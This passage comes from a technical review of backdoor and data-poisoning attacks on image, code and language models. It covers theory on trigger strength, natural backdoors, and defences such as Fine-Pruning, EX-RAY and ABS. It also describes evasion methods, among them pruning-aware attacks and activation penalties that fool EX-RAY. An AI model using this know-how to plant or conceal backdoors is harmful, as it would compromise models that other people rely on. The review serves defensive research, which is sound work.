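$$\frac{\pi A_{\text{train}}}{2 + \pi A_{\text{train}}^2}$$

This has the same form as the expression for $h_v$, and it peaks at $A_{\text{train}} = \sqrt{2/\pi}$. The trigger's effect on a test input is this weight multiplied by $A_{\text{test}}$. If the training and test strengths are equal, the product is $e/(e+2)$, which increases with strength. If the test strength is fixed, the effect is proportional to the weight, so it peaks at the same training strength.

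In the earlier example, with $S = 2$ and $\pi = 1\%$, training and testing at a strength of 23 gave 90% success. If the test strength stays at 23, lowering the training strength to 14 increases success to about 95%, and raising it to 60 reduces success to about 36%.

The trade-off between strength and rarity also holds in Flynn and colleagues' formula. When the poisoning rate is low, $a$ and $c$ are nearly proportional to it, so the highest possible weight, $a/(2\sqrt{bc})$, is nearly proportional to its square root. If the rate falls a hundredfold, even an attacker who always picks the best training strength needs a test trigger about 10 times as strong, as in Seddik and Seddik's linear model.

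In the images Hayase and Oh designed, the training triggers became fainter as the number of poisoned images fell, whereas in the formula the best training strength, $\sqrt{b/c}$, increases as poison gets rarer. The difference probably arises because Hayase and Oh optimized each image individually, starting from a training image whose clean version stayed in the data with its correct label. The poisoned and clean versions are almost identical, so the trigger is nearly all that distinguishes them, and even a faint one can get a large weight. Flynn and colleagues chose their poisoned examples at random, so ordinary variation between images could obscure a faint trigger.

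### Which directions are cheapest

The direction of a trigger can matter as much as its strength. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the most damaging trigger of a given strength points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. The classifier can put a large weight on such a direction without adding much noise to its answers. They also tested ResNet-18 with triggers in 20 directions, ranging from very low to very high variance, at a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack was again most effective in low-variance directions.

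*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for a broader range of models and data distributions. It defines an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs are both comparable to a clean model's error on clean data. A trigger of a given size works best in the direction where the density of clean data falls most steeply. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger along it can succeed.

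Seddik and Seddik's written explanation contradicts both results, but their formula agrees with them. They describe $T$ as large when the trigger is "hidden in the noise", meaning that it points in a direction in which the data already vary a lot, and conclude that such triggers are cheaper. If $v$ is one of the principal directions of the data and the standard deviation along it is $s$, however, then

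$$T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v} = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{A}{T} = As$$

The attacker needs a strength $\alpha$ proportional to the standard deviation in the trigger's direction, so high-variance directions require stronger triggers. If $A$ has to be 23, the trigger needs a strength of 2.3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 46 in a direction with a standard deviation of 2.

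This error in the prose does not affect the two exponents, because $T$ enters both budget curves in the same way. But it changes how to read the experiments on image data, where the trigger pointed in the direction of highest variance. Seddik and Seddik chose that direction to represent a stealthy attacker, but according to their formula it requires the strongest trigger. A trigger in a low-variance direction can be statistically conspicuous and still hard to see, because a change of many standard deviations may be tiny in absolute terms if clean images hardly vary in that direction.

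### A rate is not a count

The budget curve relates trigger strength to the poisoned share of the data. For a fixed trigger that share is fixed, so if the training set grows tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples. The curve therefore does not imply the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the training set, although Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to it.

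To keep the number of poisoned examples constant instead, the attacker would have to strengthen the trigger as the clean data grow. With $N$ poisoned examples among $n$, the required strength is

$$A \propto \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{1/2} \text{ in the linear model}, \qquad A \propto \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{1/4} \text{ in the quadratic model}$$

In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the poisoning rate was about 22 times lower for the largest language model than for the smallest. To compensate, the trigger would have to be about 4.7 times as strong under the linear model and about 2.2 times as strong under the quadratic model, but the same trigger was enough at every size. Feature learning weakens the dependence on the amount of clean data, but for a constant number of poisons to work at constant trigger strength, the required strength could not depend on the amount of clean data at all,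 which means an exponent of zero.

The models could still fit the language-model results if the trigger was far stronger than necessary. A string that almost never occurs in clean text resembles a direction with almost no variance, so $A$ could be very large. With $S = 2$ and $A = 1{,}000$, even the linear model would reach 90% success with about 0.0005% of the class poisoned. The attack would then work at many poisoning rates, and adding clean data would make no visible difference.

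But this would not explain why 100 documents failed at every model size while 250 succeeded. Seddik and Seddik derive their main formulas from a loss averaged over unlimited data, so the formulas don't include the number of examples or training steps. A theory must include at least one of these to explain a threshold in the number of examples.

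## 100,000 image classifiers: is a trigger just another feature?

Li and Liu, like Seddik and Seddik, treat the trigger as foreign to the data and unrelated to any feature that helps with the real task. Khaddaj and colleagues disagree and regard the trigger as a feature like any other. If they are right, backdoors need no special explanation, because a good classifier has to learn rare features from a few examples anyway, and an attacker adds one more.

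### Hats and tennis balls

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers and look for them with robust statistics, which deals with partly corrupted data. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the uncorrupted data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one there is no basis for calling a red square an anomaly and a hat a normal part of a picture.

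They illustrate this with two demonstrations on ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures. Every label in the training set was still correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but possible. Networks trained on these pictures were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In the other, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers work in a similar way on CIFAR-10.

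Suppose one person pastes hats onto cat pictures, another photographs cats in hats, and the two datasets are identical. No algorithm could use the data alone to identify which one contains an attack. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about the data or the trigger, such as that triggers are small.

This may also be why a few examples are enough to teach a network a trigger. Levine and Feizi designed a classifier whose answers provably stay the same when an attacker alters a limited number of training examples. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, it can tolerate only a few altered examples before its accuracy suffers, because many useful features occur in only a few training images. A network that ignored every pattern found in only a few dozen examples would be safer from backdoors, but it would also fail to learn a breed of dog that appears just as rarely.

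### Measuring the strength of a feature

To turn the idea into something measurable, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a function $\phi$ that equals 1 if an image contains a certain thing and 0 if it does not. The training examples that contain it are its support. They measure a network's output by its margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means that the network gives the label. The function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ other examples with it were in the training set. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

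$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

By this definition, grass should be a weak feature and a rare dog breed a strong one, because each new picture of the breed noticeably improves the network's answers on it.

The researchers first estimated the strength of the red square on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset, so the number of poisoned images varied by chance from network to network. For each image, they averaged the margins of networks that had trained on the same number of poisoned images but not on that image, so memorizing it could not raise its margin. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in the training set, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

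However, the method can't measure the effect of the first few dozen poisoned images. A random half of the data nearly always contains between 215 and 285 of the 500 poisoned images, so the curves only show what one more adds when the network already has about 250.

### Eight attacks and one exception

Khaddaj and colleagues then repeated the procedure for eight attacks, with 100,000 networks for each. To estimate strength from so many networks, they used a linear approximation that predicts the margin on an image $z$ by adding up weights $w_{z,i}$, one for each training image $i$ that the network saw. With $p$ poisoned images among $n$, the strength of the trigger on image $z$ is approximately

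$$s(z) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\ \text{poisoned}} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\ \text{clean}} w_{z,i}$$

This is the average influence of a poisoned image on $z$ minus the average influence of a clean one. If the trigger is a strong feature, the value should be high when $z$ is poisoned and low when $z$ is clean. The researchers measured how well the value separates poisoned images from clean ones with the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher value than a random clean one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

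| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 1.5% | 87.94% | 99.9% |
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 5% | 96.38% | 60.9% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 1.5% | 50.49% | 98.0% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 5% | 99.21% | 97.7% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 1.5% | 15.66% | 99.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 5% | 58.57% | 99.9% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images | 5% | 26.09% | 97.0% |
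| Clean-label, undistorted images | 10% | 50.62% | 98.3% |

The AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% for seven of the attacks, but only 60.9% for trigger A at a poisoning rate of 5%. That attack used 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250. The effect had saturated at that number, so the margin on poisoned images no longer changed as more were added, and the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers instead trained on random subsets of 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images, the strength became measurable and the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

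The poisoning rate was 5% in both kinds of subset, so it cannot explain the change. The number of poisoned images can explain it, as in the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, although the smaller subsets also meant less clean data and fewer training steps. For this trigger, poisoned images beyond roughly a thousand added nothing. The backdoor probably worked with far fewer, because the network gives the attacker's label as soon as the margin is positive, and the margin can keep growing long after that.

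The exception also shows that strength at a single point is a poor guide to how well an attack works. The trigger with almost no measurable strength succeeded 96.38% of the time, while one of the attacks with near-perfect separation succeeded only 15.66%.

### Strong somewhere, or strongest?

Khaddaj and colleagues build a defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, compared with all others that have equally many examples. They justify it with the mean value theorem. A network without the backdoor does badly on triggered images with the attacker's label, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low. A network with the backdoor does well on them, so $g_\phi(p)$ is high. The strengths along the way add up to the difference:

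$$g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0) = s_\phi(0) + s_\phi(1) + \dots + s_\phi(p-1)$$

If 500 poisoned images raise the margin from $-6$ to $6$, the average strength is 0.024 per image, and the strength must reach at least this value for some $k$. But if the whole rise comes from the first 100 images, an estimate made at $k = 250$ will miss it, as happened with the saturated trigger.

The theorem also doesn't compare the trigger with other features. A rare breed of dog whose 500 pictures raise the margin from $-6$ to $6$ meets the same condition. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to look for the attacker's trigger first. This doesn't quite follow, because they measure a feature's strength on images that already contain it. The rest of such an image usually supports the label too, whereas a trigger has to override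 the rest of the image.

The high AUROC values, calculated using the true list of poisoned images, show that these images influence each other much more than they influence clean ones. Pictures of a rare dog breed might do the same, so the values don't show that the trigger is the strongest feature, although the paper presents them as support for that assumption.

The defence itself is a better test. It searches for groups of images that strongly reinforce each other, without knowing which images are poisoned. Its scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of 74.4% to 95.5%. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the training set (a fifth for the saturated attack) and trained new networks on the rest. In all eight settings, the attack success rate fell to between 0.77% and 3.56%, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. This is good evidence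 that these triggers are among the strongest features in CIFAR-10, but weaker evidence that they are the strongest, because a tenth of the training set is 5,000 images, far more than the 750 that the dirty-label attacks poisoned at the lower rate.

### Evidence and arbitrary links

A tennis ball in a photograph is evidence for the label "tennis ball", so a classifier that gives this answer is not malfunctioning. The link between a red square and "dog" is arbitrary, since the attacker could have chosen "ship" and the attack would have worked much the same way. This difference seems important, but the network can't detect it during training because it receives only pixels and labels. The difference would show up in photographs from another source, where tennis balls would still go with their label but red squares would not go with dogs.

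Arbitrary links also occur in data that nobody has tampered with. The metal token that helped a network predict pneumonia had no more to do with the disease than a red square has to do with dogs. Arbitrariness therefore distinguishes bad evidence from good, and some natural features are bad evidence, just as triggers are.

A trigger learned from mislabelled images also differs from an ordinary feature in that it doesn't help the network classify any clean picture, whereas learning to recognize antlers helps it classify other pictures of deer. Jin, Sun and Rinard based a defence on this, assuming that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. In tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, the defence reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in six of the eight settings, slightly better than their own method. It did worse in the two clean-label settings with undistorted images, where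 the attacks still succeeded 9.90% and 26.07% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the defence makes an assumption. But a mild assumption was enough to find most of these triggers, so they were not ordinary features in every respect.

### Triggers in networks that nobody poisoned

If triggers resemble natural features, networks trained on clean data should contain patterns that work like triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for these natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet. To count, a backdoor had to be a fixed change to the input that makes the model give most inputs a chosen label but would not change a person's answer. For each of many known attacks, they used optimization to look for a trigger of the same type, no larger than the attack's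 own.

They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target label for 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed 90% of the answers tested. Across 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural patches succeeded an average of 88.31% of the time, and natural blended patterns 86.39%.

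The highest average, 99.95%, is one of the less surprising results, because it came from replacing half of the picture with part of an image from another class, which would confuse many people too. For warps of the WaNet type, the average was only 31.50%, and Tao and colleagues concluded that natural backdoors of this type do not exist, since such distortions don't occur in real photographs. Yet networks readily learn the WaNet trigger from poisoned data, so a trigger can be easy to plant without resembling anything in the clean data.

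How the researchers found these patterns also limits the comparison. An attacker chooses the trigger before training, whereas Tao and colleagues searched for patterns that an already trained network responded to. They showed that small patterns can control an ordinary network, but not that one would respond to a pattern chosen in advance.

The patterns seem to come mostly from the data. When the researchers optimized triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with different designs, most succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The researchers suspect the networks learned the same superficial features from the shared training set.

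Some researchers prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. They make this argument in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. They also warn that a detector could flag a clean model with such a vulnerability as poisoned.

Natural triggers are much weaker in models that work with program code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that would change a model's output, in 44 combinations of model, task and target. Of the 38 combinations with a reported success rate, 30 had rates below 10%, although the paper describes natural backdoors as prevalent. Only three had rates above 50%, all in detecting defective code, and the highest was 73.82%. Planted triggers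 succeeded almost every time on that task.

Their evidence on causes again points to the data. In code search, the name "filename" occurs unusually often in functions whose descriptions contain the word "file". One natural trigger that included "filename" moved code up to an average position 31% of the way down the search results, compared with 41% without that word. But the most strongly associated words, used by themselves, worked only slightly better than random ones, so a simple correlation in the data accounts for only part of the effect.

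### Looking inside the network

A trigger that looks like a natural feature from the outside might still work differently inside the network. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2021) claim that this internal difference can usually be used to tell planted triggers from natural ones. They took up the problem because programs that scan models for backdoors also find natural triggers and raise false alarms.

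Suppose that a scanner finds a pattern that makes a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. EX-RAY compares the network's activations for the two classes in one hidden layer. If $a$ stands for the activations on a stop sign and $b$ for those on a speed-limit sign, it looks for the smallest set of neurons, described by a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, for which exchanging activations also exchanges the answers:

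$$(1-M)\,a + M\,b \rightarrow \text{speed limit}, \qquad (1-M)\,b + M\,a \rightarrow \text{stop}$$

The products here are taken neuron by neuron. The resulting mask $M_1$ marks the features that distinguish the two classes. A second mask, $M_2$, comes from comparing stop signs with the same stop signs plus the trigger. EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right)$$

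where the sums run over neurons and $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. There is also a second check, in which each mask has to work in place of the other. The reasoning is that a natural trigger should consist of features of the target class, as the tennis ball does, while a planted one should reach the same answer through features that have little to do with that class.

Liu and colleagues tested this on thousands of models from the TrojAI programme's competition. In one set, a scanner correctly flagged 254 of 276 models with a planted polygon trigger, but also flagged 218 of 552 clean models. Adding EX-RAY reduced the flagged models to 198 poisoned and 19 clean, and raised accuracy from 71.0% to 88.3%. The internal difference is therefore real and large on average. But EX-RAY misclassified 56 of the 254 detected backdoors as natural features, so planted triggers don't always show this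 difference.

EX-RAY measures how closely a trigger resembles its target class. Natural triggers usually have this resemblance, but a planted trigger can have it too, and a natural one can lack it. EX-RAY failed on a poisoned model whose planted trigger was a red polygon and whose two classes were signs that differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, so the trigger used the same features that distinguished the classes. EX-RAY also wrongly flagged a clean model whose two classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance could turn one into the other, so the trigger didn't have to resemble the target.

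An attacker who controls training can also remove most of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained a network with an added penalty that made its activations on triggered images resemble those on the target class. With a strong penalty, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, and EX-RAY could catch the model only by also flagging 65% of clean models. The strong penalty also reduced accuracy on clean images to 82%, from 89% with a weak one.

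Other experiments also found differences between planted and natural triggers. The STRIP defence overlays a suspicious image with clean ones and relies on a planted trigger still dominating the network's answer. When Tao and colleagues tried it on natural patches that work on all classes, it protected only 3 of 20 ImageNet models reasonably well, because the patches blended in with the features of the other images. In a code model, Chen and colleagues found that a planted trigger shifted the last layer's activations by an average distance of 7.82, compared with 2.82 for a natural trigger in a clean model. But the planted trigger also worked much more reliably, and a trigger that changes more answers should shift the activations more.

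### What "different in kind" would have to mean

The dispute cannot be settled if "planted" refers only to where a pattern came from, because training on two identical datasets gives the same range of networks, no matter who put the hats on the cats. If planted triggers differ in kind from natural features, the difference has to be in the trained network or in the way it learned.

Testing for such a property requires comparing triggers with natural features that are otherwise similar. Compared with most natural features, a planted trigger usually varies less, predicts its label more reliably and, in dirty-label attacks, points to a different label from the rest of the image. Any of these differences could make a feature easier to learn or change which neurons the network uses for it, whether or not an attacker planted it. None of these studies controlled for all three differences.

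A fairer experiment would use two copies of a dataset. It would add a real object, such as a hat, to 500 images from many classes in one copy and a synthetic patch to the same 500 images in the other, then relabel those images "cat" in both. The curves $g_\phi(k)$ would show whether networks need the same number of examples to learn each, including the effect of the first few dozen examples, which the 100,000 networks could not reveal. If networks needed somewhat fewer examples of the patch, its simplicity could explain the gap, and the difference would be one of degree. EX-RAY's borderline cases fit a difference of degree better than a sharp division. The difference would be one of kind if, even in matched pairs, networks consistently processed planted triggers with neurons that do little on clean images, and natural features with neurons also used for ordinary classification.

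## Inside poisoned image classifiers: dormant neurons and trigger pathways

Backdoors can sit in dormant neurons, which hardly activate on clean inputs, or in busy ones. A backdoor in dormant neurons would be easy to explain, because training could use parts of the network that the ordinary task doesn't need and leave clean accuracy unchanged. Gu and colleagues reported the first evidence of dormant-neuron backdoors in 2017, when they found neurons in a traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. Later researchers found backdoors in both kinds of neuron by removing neurons, stimulating them and comparing their gradients.

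### Removing the quietest neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran the first systematic test in *Fine-Pruning*. They argued that a successful backdoor implies spare learning capacity, since the network learns to misbehave on triggered inputs while still working on clean ones. They planted backdoors in a face recognizer (triggered by sunglasses), a recognizer of spoken digits (a noise pattern) and a traffic-sign detector (a sticky note). They then ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and pruned (removed) the neurons one by one, starting with the least active.

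Pruning first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated. Attack success collapsed at this stage, once 68% to 82% of the layer was gone, while clean accuracy held up. Further pruning removed neurons that the ordinary task needed. When the researchers stopped pruning at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Most of the layer was therefore unnecessary for the ordinary task, and the backdoors depended on some of those unneeded neurons.

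Dormant neurons could also protect a backdoor from later clean training. If a neuron with activation $h_j$ contributes to a score $s$ through a weight $w_j$, the gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,h_j$$

When $h_j$ is zero on every clean input, clean examples never change $w_j$. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place, but their results only partly support the explanation. Fine-tuning lowered attack success on traffic signs only from 99.1% to 92.1%, but removed the face backdoor completely. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers that supply the dormant neurons' inputs, so clean data can still affect these neurons indirectly.

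### Moving the backdoor into busy neurons

The same researchers then designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a network on clean data, prunes its dormant neurons, and retrains the smaller network on poisoned data. If the network can't learn both the original task and the backdoor, the attacker puts a neuron back and tries again. Finally, the attacker restores the pruned neurons with lower biases, so they stay inactive on clean inputs and act as decoys.

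Clean and triggered inputs now activated the same neurons, which made up about 16% of the last convolutional layer in the face network, 15% in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network. The attack success rate was 99.8% for faces and 78% for speech, about the same as before. For traffic signs, it fell from 99% to 90%. Pruning removed the decoys first. Reducing the speech attack's success rate to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

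A backdoor therefore doesn't need dormant neurons in this layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that it can depend on how strongly a neuron activates, or on suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. A small example shows how busy neurons can do both jobs. Suppose that two neurons have equal activations, $h_1 = h_2$, on every clean input, and that training adds the term

$$c\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

to the score of the attacker's class. The term is zero on all clean inputs, so clean accuracy stays the same. If the trigger raises $h_1$ by 3 and leaves $h_2$ alone, the score rises by $3c$. Neither neuron is dormant, but the difference between them is a direction in activation space that clean data don't use. A dormant neuron is the special case in which the unused direction belongs to a single neuron.

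### One neuron that raises one class

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, a separate group, built a scanner on the assumption that stimulating one neuron can bring out a backdoor. ABS runs a clean image $i$ through the network and holds every activation in a layer fixed except one. It varies that activation, $x$, and records the score $Z_{t,i}(x)$ of each class $t$. If $x_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on image $i$, its effect on class $t$ is

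$$\min_i\left[\max_x Z_{t,i}(x) - Z_{t,i}(x_i)\right]$$

The formula takes the minimum over images because a trigger should work on any image, while a neuron that detects an ordinary feature tends to raise a class's score on only some of them. ABS selects neurons that raise one class's score much more than any other's, then searches for an input pattern that produces the required activation. It counts the model as poisoned only if adding that pattern to clean images changes the model's predictions.

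The researchers tested ABS on 177 poisoned and 144 clean models. With one clean image per class, it detected more than 90% of the poisoned models in most settings. A single neuron was therefore often sufficient to produce the attacker's class, though the backdoor may also have used others. The researchers also acknowledge that neurons for strong ordinary features can raise a class's score in the same way.

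The single-neuron assumption held less well across a wider range of attacks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, ran ABS on CIFAR-10 networks with 14 different backdoors, and it flagged only six. It missed WaNet, for instance, but flagged networks that had learned the same kind of warp without WaNet's mismatched training examples. One neuron may not be enough for the more exact rule those examples require. ABS's search for an input pattern could also have failed for other reasons.

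The ABS paper describes an attack that deliberately reuses existing neurons. The attacker picks neurons in a trained model, designs a trigger that excites them unusually strongly, and retrains part of the network so that this excitation leads to the target class. Retraining only has to change how the network responds to these neurons, since they already react to the trigger.

### Five per cent of a network

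A neuron that reacts strongly to one part of an image can still have a low average activation. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared several summaries of a neuron's activation across an image and found that backdoors distort the peak value more than the overall size. One would expect this from a small patch, because it excites a neuron at a single spot.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons by perturbing the network rather than ranking neurons by activation. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, choosing the factors that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Poisoned networks lost accuracy more easily than a clean one, and most of their errors assigned images to the attacker's class, even though none of the images had a trigger.

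The explanation is that a dormant neuron can be close to activating. Suppose that a ReLU neuron receives a weighted input of 2 on a clean image and has a bias of $-3$. The sum is $-1$, so the output is zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives

$$1.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 3 = 1.0$$

and the neuron becomes active without the trigger.

Wu and Wang used this sensitivity to decide which neurons to prune. Using only 500 clean images, they reduced attack success in a 4,810-neuron ResNet-18 to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the other. Clean accuracy dropped by an average of 1.47 percentage points. For the Blend attack, removing 233 neurons (4.8%) reduced success from 100% to 0.46%. Fine-Pruning, which prunes the last convolutional layer and fine-tunes the network, left the same attack at 65.39%. Much of the Blend backdoor must therefore have been outside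 that layer's least active neurons.

However, backdoor neurons were not cleanly separate from the others. When Wu and Wang ranked neurons only by their importance for clean accuracy, removing just over 5% also disabled the backdoor. But clean accuracy began to fall significantly, because the ranking mixed useful neurons with harmful ones.

The separation between neurons that respond to the trigger and those that process clean images can also vary between layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%. This suggests that a few early neurons detected the trigger and passed the signal to later neurons that also helped to recognize digits.

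### Angles between gradients

Zhang and colleagues approached separation through training instead of through individual neurons. Let $g_b$ be the average gradient of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, and $g_c$ the average gradient on clean images. A small training step on clean data with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c = -\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\varphi$$

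where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are orthogonal, at 90°, the clean step leaves the backdoor as it was. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole course of training in the lazy approximation. If clean training moves the parameters in a direction orthogonal to the gradient of the network's output on a triggered image, that output stays the same.

One experiment tested how long a backdoor lasts by training a ResNet-18 on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The BadNets trigger still worked every time.

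The angles themselves are less clear-cut. For 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, they ranged from 43° to 79° after 100 epochs. Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in treating about 70° as orthogonal for deep networks. But even 79° has a cosine of 0.19, and all the angles are below 90°, so by the formula above a clean step would slightly lower the backdoor loss. The two tasks were therefore not in conflict at the points measured, though they were not fully independent.

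Their other measure, linearity, applies to the trigger's pathway, which is the set of neurons in each layer that contribute most to the network's response to triggered images. They added random noise to the pathway's inputs and checked how well a linear formula predicted the change in its outputs, with a score of 1 meaning perfect prediction. A network poisoned with BadNets scored 0.99, compared with 0.47 for a clean network. A pathway of strongly active ReLU neurons behaves like a linear function, so selecting neurons for their high activation may account for some of the score.

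Zhang and colleagues expected pruning to work best on backdoors whose gradients are nearly orthogonal to the clean ones. The table shows eight of their attacks, each of which succeeded at least 94% of the time before pruning.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Success after Fine-Pruning | Success after Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 79° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 3.80% |
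| Lira | Faint noise from a trained network | 73° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 21.69% |
| Blend | Pattern mixed into the image | 73° | 1.00 | 5.93% | 14.10% |
| SIG | Wave pattern | 72° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 0.88% |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 65° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.74% |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 62° | 0.82 | 0.58% | 3.46% |
| Reflection | Reflection of another image | 61° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 94.27% |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 94.90% |

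The two attacks with the smallest angles survived both defences. Among the rest, the angle predicts little. Lira and SIG, with angles of 72° to 73°, mostly survived Fine-Pruning, while the Instagram and WaNet backdoors, with angles of 62° to 65°, almost disappeared. SIG did not survive the other pruning method, so its backdoor could be separated from the ordinary task, but not by removing the least active neurons in the last layer, as Fine-Pruning does.

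### Patterns the network never trained on

If a backdoor uses a direction in activation space, other patterns that push activations the same way should also set it off. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, tests this idea. For a chosen layer, the researchers computed the average activations on clean images, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and on the same images with the trigger, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$. The normalized difference is the backdoor direction:

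$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

They then took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and shifted their activations along $d$ without changing any pixels. The average probability of the attacker's class was about 7% before the shift. It rose to about 90% at 0.6 of the distance that the real BadNets trigger moves an image, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Shifting along one direction therefore reproduced the trigger's effect on images with very different content.

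Next, the researchers searched for alternative triggers, which are new pixel patterns that make the network predict the attacker's class and also move activations along $d$. They optimized a separate pattern for each image and limited the change in each colour value to an eighth of its range. Across three datasets, two networks and four attacks, these patterns succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time. The patterns often still worked after a defence disabled the original trigger. After one defence, the original triggers succeeded 7% to 10% of the time, while the alternative ones succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

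These results fit the idea that the network learned a direction rather than an exact pattern, but they don't prove it. Optimized patterns can also push a clean network towards a chosen class, as the natural backdoors of Tao and colleagues show. The main comparison with clean networks used only the original trigger, which had almost no effect on them, so it doesn't show how often patterns optimized for the target class would have succeeded.

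The researchers also ran a standard attack that targeted the same class but ignored $d$. With the same limit on colour changes, it did at least as well in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18. Successful patterns are therefore easy to find without using the backdoor direction, and some may rely on ordinary features of the target class. According to the paper, patterns from the standard attack can also align with $d$, which is better evidence because that attack did not reward alignment.

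The learned rule is broader than the training pattern by an amount that seems to vary with the task. Some *BackdoorBench* networks responded to a patch in the opposite top corner, while Souly and colleagues' models, which switch to German after a trigger, mostly did not respond to phrases similar to it.

### Was the spare capacity necessary?

Pruning a trained network shows which neurons its backdoor uses, but ordinary pruning results can't show whether the backdoor needed those neurons. Gradient descent can change unused neurons without reducing clean accuracy, so a backdoor will tend to form in them even if busy neurons would also have worked. Pruning would give the same result if the backdoor could only have formed in unused neurons.

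To tell them apart, researchers have to restrict the network before it learns the backdoor. The pruning-aware attack came closest to this, and the backdoor still formed. But it restricted only one layer, and the remaining neurons could still have had unused directions like the one in the two-neuron example. Counting dormant neurons doesn't measure this broader form of spare capacity. Manoj and Blum proposed a measure that covers it, called memorization capacity, which is the number of arbitrary behaviours that a kind of model can add without errors on normal data.

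Theory suggests that a model can learn a trigger direction from very little data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds a single training example $x_p = ru$, where $u$ is a chosen direction and $r$ is the strength. If $r$ is large enough, this example can steer training with limited effect on the clean task.

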